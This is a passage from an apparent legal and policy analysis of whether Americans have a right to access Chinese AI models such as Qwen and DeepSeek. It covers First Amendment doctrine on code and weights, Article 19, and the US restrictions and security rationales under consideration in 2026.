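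Commentators disagree about how far the user is the author. Mark and Scher concede that a prompt gives less control than a paintbrush, but think that an unpredictable tool can still convey its user's message. Brown reports the philosopher Sarah Fisher's argument that the model makes too many of the detailed choices for the user to be the sole author. Even if Mark and Scher are right, their argument gives little support to someone who only wants to read the answers. The government could also point out that many American models will help draft a letter, so losing one tool barely limits what the user can say.

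A US host such as AWS strengthens the legal position considerably, because it has its own rights and, on Conway's reasoning, could also assert its customers' rights. Her decision does not bind other courts, but this part rests on well-established Supreme Court cases.

### Weights and computer code

A restriction on open weights restricts a file that hardly anyone can read. Courts considered a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but the rules treated putting it on the internet as an export.

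In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

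Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function.

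Mark and Scher argue that model weights are not protected speech. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages and discuss them, but they don't discuss a trillion parameters individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and state that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. The panel left that question open, since Bernstein's case involved only source code. The comparison is still reasonable because weights mainly determine what a computer calculates.

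A user could respond that researchers do communicate through weights, which they publish, compare and modify. That argument helps a university laboratory more than someone who wants a chatbot on a laptop. The user could instead accept that weights may not be speech and rely on the outputs they produce. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The tax burdened newspapers even though blank paper expresses nothing.

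The second response is more promising for a home user, because taking away the file of weights also takes away the outputs. It could still fail, because the Minnesota tax singled out the press, whereas a restriction on weights would cover a general-purpose tool that can also write malware or operate a bank account. If a court relied on *Junger* and *Corley*, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction aimed at what the weights can do, and stricter scrutiny to one aimed at the opinions in the outputs.

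### Four outputs compared

A ban on Qwen would block every use of the model, but a narrower law might target only certain uses. The argument that listeners have a right to receive the model's outputs is much stronger for some uses than for others.

An essay on Taiwan has the strongest claim to protection. A Qwen answer defending Beijing's position on the island would closely resemble what Corliss Lamont would have found in the *Peking Review*, and it would concern a political question on which Americans vote and argue. Mark and Scher note that no precedent treats misinformation alone as grounds for restricting speech, so errors in the essay would not remove the protection. The claim is somewhat weaker if an American product conceals that the answer comes from a Chinese model, because the reader then has less chance to discount it.

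Listeners have a strong claim to receive general medical information. An explanation of how two drugs interact is like an entry in a reference book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia that Putnam, an American company, had bought from a British publisher. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product, though it suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be one. The claim is weaker when the output is a dose recommendation for a particular patient, because states have long licensed the people who give such advice. Barthold expects broad bans on expert advice from AI to fail strict scrutiny, but a rule confined to individual treatment would have a better chance of surviving.

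A user's claim to receive working code is moderate and depends heavily on how the code is used. A student who asks DeepSeek for a sorting program and reads it to see how it works is receiving ideas, as Junger's students would have done, while a company that runs the program without reading it is using a tool. Under *Junger*, the readable code keeps some protection in either case, but the government can regulate harmful functions more easily than harmful opinions. It could probably restrict code that breaks into computer networks, even if reading that code would teach someone about security.

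A purchase by an AI agent has almost no claim to protection under the right to receive information. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks. When it buys a plane ticket, its output is an instruction to a payment system. Nobody learns anything from that instruction, and governments routinely regulate sales. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer under the federal hacking law, according to Techdirt. Courts may similarly treat purchases as the conduct of whoever sent the agent. If the agent also tells its user that fares have doubled since last week, that is information for a human reader, and the government can regulate the payment without restricting what the agent tells the user.

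## Reasons of principle for and against the right

An American who lost a court challenge to a ban on a Chinese model could still argue that the law ought to protect access to it. Defenders of free speech usually appeal to personal autonomy, self-government or the discovery of error. These grounds support access to some AI outputs much more strongly than others, and opponents of the right can use each of them to argue against it.

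### What the right is for

The argument from autonomy is that adults should decide for themselves what to believe. A government that withholds an idea because people might accept it treats them as unfit to judge. *Foreign Influence and the Immorality of Censorship* (Chauvin, 2025) quotes the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who called suppressing speech "a double wrong" because it violates the hearer's rights as well as the speaker's. On this view, it hardly matters that a machine wrote the text. Someone who asks Qwen about Taiwan, religion or a medical diagnosis still has to weigh the answer and decide what to do with it. Autonomy therefore supports access to nearly any output that a person reads, political or not.

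Self-government is a narrower ground for the right. Voters choose the officials who decide on tariffs and arms sales to Taiwan, and they cannot judge those decisions well if the same officials control which foreign sources they may read. This supports access to a model's answers about politics, history and economics, but gives little support for access to recipes or sorting programs. Brown describes the philosopher Marciel's argument that citizens have an interest both in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed. The second interest can count against access, because if a foreign model misled a million voters, everyone else would have to live with the policies those voters supported.

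The argument from error goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even a false one makes people remember why they disagree with it. Foreign opinions are especially useful because people in one country tend to share blind spots. An American could ask the Chinese model Qwen and an American model about the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, see where the answers differ and check those points. This can work even if both answers are partly wrong.

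However, someone who uses only one model is exposed to its errors without another model's answers to compare. Chinese models may also be less independent of American ones than they appear. If their developers trained them on American models' outputs, as the House Homeland Security Committee alleges, the Chinese models may have picked up some of the American models' mistakes. The argument from error is therefore a good reason to keep a variety of foreign models available, but a weak reason to protect any particular one.

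### Suppression that works

Opponents of censorship often say that foreign propaganda fails anyway, and Chauvin agrees. Russia's social media posts before the 2016 election probably reached tens of millions of Americans, but researchers found almost no effect on beliefs or votes. Microsoft reported that three later influence campaigns using generative AI had little or no impact.

Chauvin nevertheless thinks this defence is incomplete. Anyone who relies on it has to argue on the censors' terms about how dangerous the speech is, possibly against classified evidence. His own objection is that the government wrongs people when it decides for them what they may not hear, even if the propaganda is effective and suppressing it works.

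Chauvin's evidence mostly concerns fake accounts and fake news sites. A chatbot can answer one person's questions for months and adapt to each reply, so it may persuade people even though crude social media posts did not. If foreign chatbots prove persuasive, defenders of the right to use them can no longer argue that propaganda doesn't work, but they can still argue from autonomy.

Chauvin is less clear about how much the wrong should count. He concludes that autonomy provides, at a minimum, "an extra reason" against prohibition. A large enough danger can outweigh that reason, so his argument doesn't rule out a ban.

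He also urges caution on practical grounds, because officials make mistakes about what is foreign propaganda. In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department seized 152 web domains that it said the Iranian government was using for influence operations. Several apparently belonged to Iranian dissidents, refugees and religious minorities. Officials could similarly misjudge a model that an American company built from Chinese weights and retrained to remove political bias.

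### Access to foreign systems

Arun (2026) argues in *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure* that people's interest in using communicative infrastructure is separate from their interest in the ideas it carries. This infrastructure includes the press, social media and chatbots, which all shape how people find information and deal with each other. On Arun's view, if the US banned Chinese apps but let Americans read any Chinese opinion they liked, Americans would still lose something important.

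On this account, foreign systems are valuable because their makers worked under different conditions. For example, DeepSeek's engineers had limited access to advanced Nvidia chips and had to innovate to build their models. The benefits can also reach people who never use the foreign product, as happened when American platforms copied TikTok's short videos. Arun thinks the Supreme Court underestimated the burden of the TikTok law because it counted only the app's users. Arun accepts that foreign apps need regulation, but would target specific harms and keep the apps available, partly so that Americans do not have to depend on a few domestic companies.

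The point about competition applies well to AI, but other parts of Arun's argument fit chatbots less well. Much of it concerns association, the way an app brings people into contact, and someone using DeepSeek alone does not meet anyone. Arun also objects that a forced sale removes the foreign influence that made an app distinctive. A copy of DeepSeek's model on AWS keeps most of that influence, because its developers' choices are already in the weights. Arun's reasoning is therefore a strong argument against banning foreign weights, but a much weaker one against requiring only that Americans control the servers.

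Sitaraman (2022), in *The Regulation of Foreign Platforms*, also treats technology platforms as infrastructure but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares them to banking, communications, transport and energy. Firms in those sectors often become natural monopolies or gain value as more people join, and many other businesses depend on them. The US has restricted foreign control of banking since Alexander Hamilton's financial plan, and of nuclear power since the industry's first decade.

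Sitaraman argues that people who want no restrictions are defending an "open internet" that is more imagined than real. He also rejects the usual compromise, in which officials examine each company and negotiate safeguards, as too hard to administer. He would set rules for a whole sector before singling out firms. Past rules of this kind have required foreign companies to get approval before entering the market, limited how much they could own, or admitted them only if their home country admitted American firms.

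This approach is attractive because the government doesn't have to prove that any particular answer is false or harmful. If a country relies on a system that a rival controls, the rival has power over that country, even if the system has behaved perfectly so far. Sector-wide rules also give officials less opportunity to punish one company for its views than a law that names the company.

Arun replies that infrastructure for speech and association needs different treatment from banks or power stations. Excluding a chatbot deprives users of its answers, whereas capping foreign ownership of a bank doesn't restrict what its customers can read. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, warns that security rules for digital products reduce competition, invite retaliation and increase government control over speech, and that the protection they offer against foreign surveillance is easy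 to get around. Wang and Lee (2026) observe that judges first extended their traditional deference on security predictions to a major digital platform for expression when they reviewed the TikTok law.

Sitaraman's comparison is reasonable for a hosted service that many businesses depend on. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot user, who can switch to another model in minutes and gains little from other people using the same one. It fails for a copy of Qwen on a home computer, because Alibaba does not control that copy.

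### Hidden influence and state control

Autonomy is valuable only if people have a real chance to judge what they receive. Readers of an editorial can see that someone is making a case, but a chatbot user may ask a factual question and get a calm, fluent reply that leaves out a massacre or treats a disputed border as settled. The user sees no argument to reject and may believe they have researched the subject for themselves. If a developer has deliberately arranged this, protecting the user's choice to receive the answer mainly protects the developer's ability to deceive them. On this view, the government would protect people's judgement by intervening.

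Chauvin acknowledges in a footnote that the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt doubted whether people are as rational as the argument from listeners' autonomy assumes. Brown describes a related argument about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. On that argument, if free speech is valuable because it serves autonomy, truth or democracy, evidence that a technology hinders those goals is a reason to regulate it. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that covertly steered its users.

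A further objection is that the case for open debate assumes many speakers who decide separately what to say, and state-controlled sources do not decide separately. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) reports that China requires domestic AI to follow "core socialist values" and restricts outputs that may challenge state authority. Ten Chinese models could then look like ten independent sources while giving one government's view of Taiwan. An American who checked one against another would become more confident without having any new evidence. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it wrote that the TikTok law "actually vindicates" First Amendment values by preventing Beijing from manipulating public debate.

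These objections are powerful, but they don't justify keeping a model from someone who knows what it is. A historian who downloads Qwen to study how it describes the 1989 Tiananmen protests is not deceived by it. Other users may know that a model is unreliable on Chinese politics and still want it for chemistry. American developers also shape their models' answers in ways users cannot see, so an objection to hidden influence supports a rule against concealment by any developer.

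The *Peking Review* openly presented the Chinese government's views, and Americans had good reason to want to know those views when forming their own opinions of China. The danger that many Chinese models will repeat one position would be much greater if Americans did not have plenty of other models to consult, as they do now. But these replies do not help the Airbnb guest who does not know that a Chinese model is answering and so has no reason to look for a second opinion.

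### How far disclosure would help

Chauvin supports requiring people who knowingly spread a foreign government's propaganda in the US to disclose its source, because disclosure gives readers more information and leaves the decision to them. A similar rule could require any AI product to display the names of its underlying model and that model's developer. The Airbnb guest would then know which model they were using. Someone comparing several Chinese models would also have reason to suspect that their agreement about Taiwan is weak evidence.

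The label wouldn't show which answers were slanted, and the D.C. Circuit raised the same objection to relying on labels for TikTok. Slant is easier to detect in a model with open weights, because researchers can put thousands of questions to a downloaded copy and publish the results. That copy will not change afterwards, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it the day after the tests. Even with open weights, researchers could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

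Disclosure does almost nothing to address Sitaraman's concern. A business that knows its software depends on a server in China is just as vulnerable to the developer switching that server off.

Compulsory labels also carry risks. Brown reports an argument by the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert that, if labels make people trust a message less, officials will be tempted to look hardest for AI in messages they dislike. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* warns that requiring traceable origins for AI-generated material could threaten anonymous speech. Both concerns are about what people publish, so a rule requiring every supplier, including American ones, to name its model would mostly avoid them. Officials would not need to inspect messages or identify users.

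If such a rule worked, hidden influence would be a much weaker reason for a ban, and the government would have to rely mainly on data collection, dependence or some other security risk.

### Article 19 and its limits

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, states the right more explicitly than the First Amendment, which doesn't mention receiving information or borders. Article 19 of the treaty protects everyone's right to look for, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers", through any medium they choose.

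*A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, *Journal of Free Speech Law*, 2026) argues that this right covers the outputs of generative AI. People who share those outputs as part of their own speech also have a right to impart them. The phrase "information and ideas of all kinds" supports Aswad, because a person can receive information that nobody composed. A government could answer that Article 19 is about expression, and that the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) describes it as covering the receipt of "communications", which might imply a human sender. Even so, an AI user could rely on this phrase much more easily than on "the freedom of speech".

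A government may restrict the right only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Under the general comment of the committee, which monitors compliance with the treaty, the government must identify the precise threat, show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The committee says restrictions on websites and similar systems should generally target specific content, and it considers generic bans on particular sites and systems incompatible with Article 19.

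Banning every Chinese model because some give slanted answers about Taiwan would almost certainly fail this test. Banning DeepSeek's app to protect data is harder to assess, since the threat comes from the data, not from what the app tells people. But the government would at least have to explain why a narrower measure, such as keeping the data in the US, would not be enough, though the Supreme Court did not require the least restrictive measure in the TikTok case.

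An international standard also makes Americans consider what they would accept from other governments. In July 2025, Anzabi writes, a Turkish court cited public order when it blocked content from xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had produced outputs deemed insulting to President Erdoğan. To a user in Turkey, Grok is a foreign AI system. Washington could fairly say that guarding against a rival state's influence is different from protecting a president from insult. Still, because any government can claim to have the better motive, there is good reason to insist on specific evidence of a threat.

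Article 19 would be of little direct use to an American in court. The US ratified the Covenant in June 1992, according to a note accompanying the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on the treaty, but declared that its main articles were "not self-executing". *Non-Self-Executing Treaty* explains that such a declaration prevents private parties from asserting rights under the treaty in US courts but leaves the country's international obligations intact. The Supreme Court relied on the declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). *Alvarez-Machain II* (2005), a law journal article, criticizes the Court for doing so in a single sentence, without giving reasons or citing authority. The US has also not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee. A user's lawyer could still ask a judge to read an ambiguous statute in line with the treaty, but could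 not use the treaty to overturn a clear ban.

The Covenant may have more influence on AI companies than the First Amendment, which restrains only government. The committee says that governments must protect people against private acts that impair freedom of expression, so far as the right can apply between private parties. Aswad adds that global standards of corporate responsibility call on companies to respect human rights, and argues that providers of general-purpose AI should therefore respect freedom of expression in running their services.

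## Restrictions on foreign models in force and proposed

No federal law in force in December 2026 forbids private Americans from using Chinese AI models. Federal and state governments have limited what their own staff and contractors may use, and officials have considered much broader measures. The table lists nine kinds of restriction, ordered roughly by how much each would limit a private user's access. The last column shows which of the three routes to a model each restriction would close: the developer's own service, a US host or a copy on the user's machine.

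| Measure | Legal power | Example | Status in December 2026 | Routes closed to a private user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | Agencies' ordinary power to publish advice | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Issued | None |
| Ban on government devices | Control of public property and staff | Texas ban on DeepSeek, January 2025 | In force | None on personal devices |
| Procurement bar | Congress's control of spending | Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | In force, with wider bills proposed | None outside government work |
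| Limit for critical infrastructure | A new statute or sector regulators' powers | House committees' recommendation, November 2026 | Proposed | None directly |
| Liability for US hosts | Executive order, probably using emergency powers | Order considered in 2025 | Dropped | US host, if hosts withdraw |
| Supply-chain rule | Probably the Commerce Department's technology reviews under IEEPA | Draft rules of 2025 | Dropped | Potentially the developer's service, US hosts and new downloads |
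| Entity List designation | Export Control Reform Act | Zhipu (Z.ai), listed in January 2025 | In force for Zhipu, with no wider listing | None for published weights |
| App removal | PAFACA or a new statute | TikTok, January 2025 | Not used against DeepSeek | Developer's app |
| Ban on use | Act of Congress | Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill | Not enacted | All three |

### What the House committees found and recommended

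The joint report that the House's homeland security and China committees published on 20 November 2026 gives the fullest figures on American use of Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading library of open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

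Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while another's software may download the same file every time it starts a new machine. The committees' three case studies are more informative. The delivery company DoorDash told them it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost it at least $5,000 to run, a low threshold for a company of its size. Airbnb uses a version of Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, in addition to the assistant that talks to guests. It has since said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Both accounts can be true, since a few models can handle a large volume of work.

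Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law. The two chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They think a model would be harder to remove than a radio mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

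Given that comparison, the report's 12 recommendations are restrained. As Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe them, some would bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with limited waivers, from federal systems and contractors' work for the government. Others call for an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists an AI product's components. None would impose a general ban. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for its guests, and people could keep running small Chinese models at home.

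The chairmen also want to win customers away from Chinese models. On the day they published the report, they urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Software companies are wary of restrictions that go further. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, made that request on 2 December.

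### Warnings and disclosure

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI developers. The agencies assessed that six leading developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models (train other models on their outputs), probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory did not restrict access to Chinese models, and users have no grounds to challenge it in court because the government may state its own views without satisfying either level of scrutiny.

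Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, predicted in July 2026 that warnings alone could drive American firms away from Chinese models. This is plausible because large companies must satisfy insurers and government customers and can usually find another model. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch models for most of its uses almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take six months. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, a source familiar with the government's discussions described a similar approach already under way that combined procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation and public pressure on companies.

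So far there is little sign that firms are abandoning Chinese models. In October, the month after the advisory, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. This is weak evidence against Ball's view, since OpenRouter's customers may care more about price and less about the US government's views than a large bank does. The advisory was also mainly about how Chinese developers had trained their models, and a warning that the models were unsafe to run might have more effect.

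The objection to relying on warnings is that it bypasses Congress. To pass a ban, members would have to agree on a text and vote on it publicly, and the government would have to defend it in court. If officials instead persuade AWS to drop Qwen, its customers lose access without a vote and have no statute to challenge, though anyone already running Qwen at home can keep using it. Supporters can reply that companies deserve accurate security advice and remain free to ignore it. That is true as long as officials only give information, but not if they make threats, which can turn a company's decision into state action.

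In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. A compulsory notice would put more pressure on companies than an advisory. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

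A company could challenge such a rule as compelled speech, and the D.C. Circuit has ruled both ways on required disclosures. In *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* (2014), the court upheld labels showing the country that meat came from. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), it struck down a rule that made companies say on their websites if they had not found their products to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court thought this forced companies to confess moral responsibility for the conflict. "This assistant runs on Qwen" is a plain fact, like meat's country of origin, but a notice designed to shame companies on their own websites somewhat resembles the minerals rule. Users would have little to object to, since the notice would give them more information without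 restricting what they receive.

### Government devices

Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In March, Reuters reported that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had told staff not to use it on government equipment.

Congress went further in the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section also covers other AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A separate provision keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird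 AI Provisions*. The rest of the government has no uniform rule. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Device bans are easier to defend than rules for private citizens, because the government is deciding how people use its own equipment. The leading example is *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* (2023), which concerned an earlier Texas ban on using TikTok on state devices and networks, including those at public universities. The coalition, a group of academics and others who study technology, sued on behalf of its members. One of them, Jacqueline Vickery of the University of North Texas, studied young people's use of social media and said the ban had disrupted her research and teaching.

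Judge Robert Pitman upheld the ban. He treated the state's devices and networks as a nonpublic forum, which is government property not opened to the public for speech. Restrictions there only have to be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. Pitman accepted that Texas's concern about data justified the ban under this test, and he noted that academics could still use TikTok on their own devices if they stayed off the state's networks.

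The same reasoning would easily cover DeepSeek's app on a tax inspector's work phone. The inspector has no right to choose what software the state installs, and can still use DeepSeek at home. But *Abbott* does not support a ban on using the app at home, because Pitman relied on both the state's ownership of the equipment and the alternatives that remained.

### Why public universities are the hard case

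A public university belongs to the state, but its staff are supposed to investigate things the state may dislike. The university also provides the library, laboratory and internet connection that students and academics use.

Earlier cases leave the strength of an academic's claim uncertain. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". But in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), the Fourth Circuit upheld a Virginia law that made state employees, including professors, get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers. It held that if the Constitution protects academic freedom beyond the rights every citizen has, that protection belongs to the university, not the individual professor. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public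 employees say as part of their official duties, but it left open whether this applies to scholarship and teaching.

Open weights make the academic's claim stronger than it was in *Abbott*. Pitman accepted Texas's ban because TikTok collected data, whereas a university that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own computers sends nothing to China. The state would need another reason, such as a fear of hidden flaws in the model. Pitman's point about personal devices is also less convincing, because a professor can open TikTok on a phone but is unlikely to have a home computer that can hold a 520-gigabyte model. The university's machines may be the only affordable way to study it, unless the professor rents servers privately.

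An exemption for research would solve most of this problem. The 2026 defence act lets the Secretary of Defense grant waivers for scientific research and evaluation, among other purposes, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Under Pitman's test, a state would not have to offer an exemption, because a reasonable rule need not be the narrowest one. But the state would find it hard to justify, on safety grounds, stopping its computer scientists from testing Chinese models for hidden flaws.

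### Purchasing and critical infrastructure

Section 1532 also applies to defence contractors, who WilmerHale says are barred from using the same AI tools. Two proposals would widen this kind of rule. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the bill would bar every federal agency from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also bar agencies from buying software built on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. In June 2025, the leaders of the House China committee had proposed banning federal agencies from using foreign adversaries' AI, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025).

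The other proposal is section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorization bill for 2027. It names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and also covers "derivative models" made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging the restricted ones. The section would almost certainly cover Composer 2 and Tenet, and it might cover Inkling if a court decided that training partly on Kimi K2.5's answers made Inkling "substantially" derived from a restricted model.

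The 2027 bill has met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. In November Senate appropriators were still citing the bill by its number, which suggests it had not yet become law.

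The government has a strong case when it limits what it buys. It has no duty to buy Qwen, and a general who uses an American model instead loses no freedom. The case is weaker when a purchasing rule affects what a contractor does with its own money. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled for American AIDS groups, holding that Congress may decide what a programme pays for but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside it. If running a model counts as protected activity, a contractor could use that decision to challenge a rule that stopped its marketing staff from using Qwen on work unrelated to the contract.

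Even a well-drafted purchasing rule can affect private users. Harvey, the maker of Tenet, could offer law firms a product built on Kimi and sell the government a different one, but maintaining two products costs money. Zhou expects some companies that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to reduce their use of Chinese models for this reason. These companies' private customers would then lose access because of a business decision, which the customers could not challenge under the First Amendment.

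The House committees' proposed limit for critical infrastructure would bind private operators such as power companies, so the government could not defend it simply as a decision about its own property. Congress could impose the limit by statute, or regulators might use their existing powers over particular industries. The committees confine the limit to high-risk functions, which makes it easier to defend. No reader loses information when the law forbids a model to open a valve or disconnect a power line. However, a rule that covered the whole company would also interfere with engineers receiving information, for example when they ask Qwen to explain a safety standard.

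### Measures the administration considered

Axios reported in July 2026 that the administration had considered several measures in 2025 that could have amounted to bans. Officials who wanted to avoid regulating innovation stopped all of them. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the release of Moonshot's latest Kimi model had revived interest in restrictions.

One proposed executive order would have allowed US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would probably have rested on IEEPA, so hosts could have invoked the informational materials exemption. Oddly, the order as reported would have burdened only the hosts, even though users of AWS's copy of DeepSeek send no data to China and users of DeepSeek's app do. No company can honestly guarantee the security of a model with a trillion parameters,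 so many hosts would probably have stopped offering the models. Their customers would then have been in much the same position as the book buyers in *Smith v. California*.

In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. These were probably the IEEPA powers to review foreign technology that it had used against Kaspersky. It had barred the company from selling and updating its antivirus software in the US, but did not penalise people who kept using it. A similar rule could stop Hugging Face and AWS from supplying Qwen while leaving existing copies legal. Those copies would work as well as before, because an open-weight model, unlike antivirus software, does not need daily updates. The exemption would again be an obstacle to such a rule.

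The department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List. A listing restricts what people send to the named organisation, so Axios overstated its effect on people downloading open weights when it described the move as effectively cutting off US access without a licence. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.ai) in January 2025, with little effect on users of its models. AWS began offering one of them in February 2026, and Hugging Face ran another in July. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious one, since a developer may struggle to train its next model without them.

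Treasury sanctions would have a greater effect, because they usually forbid Americans to deal with a sanctioned company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions could stop an American from paying for DeepSeek's service, but would be less effective against free downloads, which the informational materials exemption may protect.

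In August 2026 the White House settled on a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Chinese models were left to separate negotiations over access and procurement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Zhou notes that by mid-October the government had added no more Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation. In November Reuters reported that officials had still stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

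### App removal and a ban on use

App stores removed TikTok for a time in January 2025 because PAFACA would have exposed them to enormous fines. The President could not easily use the act against DeepSeek, because its app probably falls outside the definition of a "foreign adversary controlled application", but Congress could pass a new law covering chatbots. Removing the app from stores would make DeepSeek's service less convenient, but people could still use the website unless the law also covered it. They could also still use copies of the model hosted in the US or on their own hardware.

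Only a ban on use would apply directly to users. Senator Hawley's bill is the closest Congress has come to such a ban, and neither the House committees nor the White House has adopted its approach.

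## The security reasons for restriction, tested one by one

A court reviewing a ban on private use would ask what danger the ban addressed and whether that danger had anything to do with the views in the models' outputs. Officials and members of Congress have given six reasons for restricting Chinese models: collection of users' data, slanted answers, hidden flaws, dangerous capabilities, the copying of American models, and economic dependence. The evidence for these reasons varies widely, and some may justify banning DeepSeek's app without justifying a ban on running a downloaded model on a laptop.

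### Collection of users' data

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, alleges that the DeepSeek app siphons Americans' data to China. DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirms that the data goes there. The committee fears that Chinese officials will obtain it. They might learn that an engineer at a defence contractor is in debt, or read an unpublished patent application that someone pasted in to have the grammar corrected.

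The fear that Chinese officials could read Americans' prompts rests on the Chinese data-access law that the US government cited against TikTok, and on how much data DeepSeek collects. Neither shows that an official has ever read an American's prompts, but the Supreme Court accepted a reasonable prediction of this kind of access in the TikTok case.

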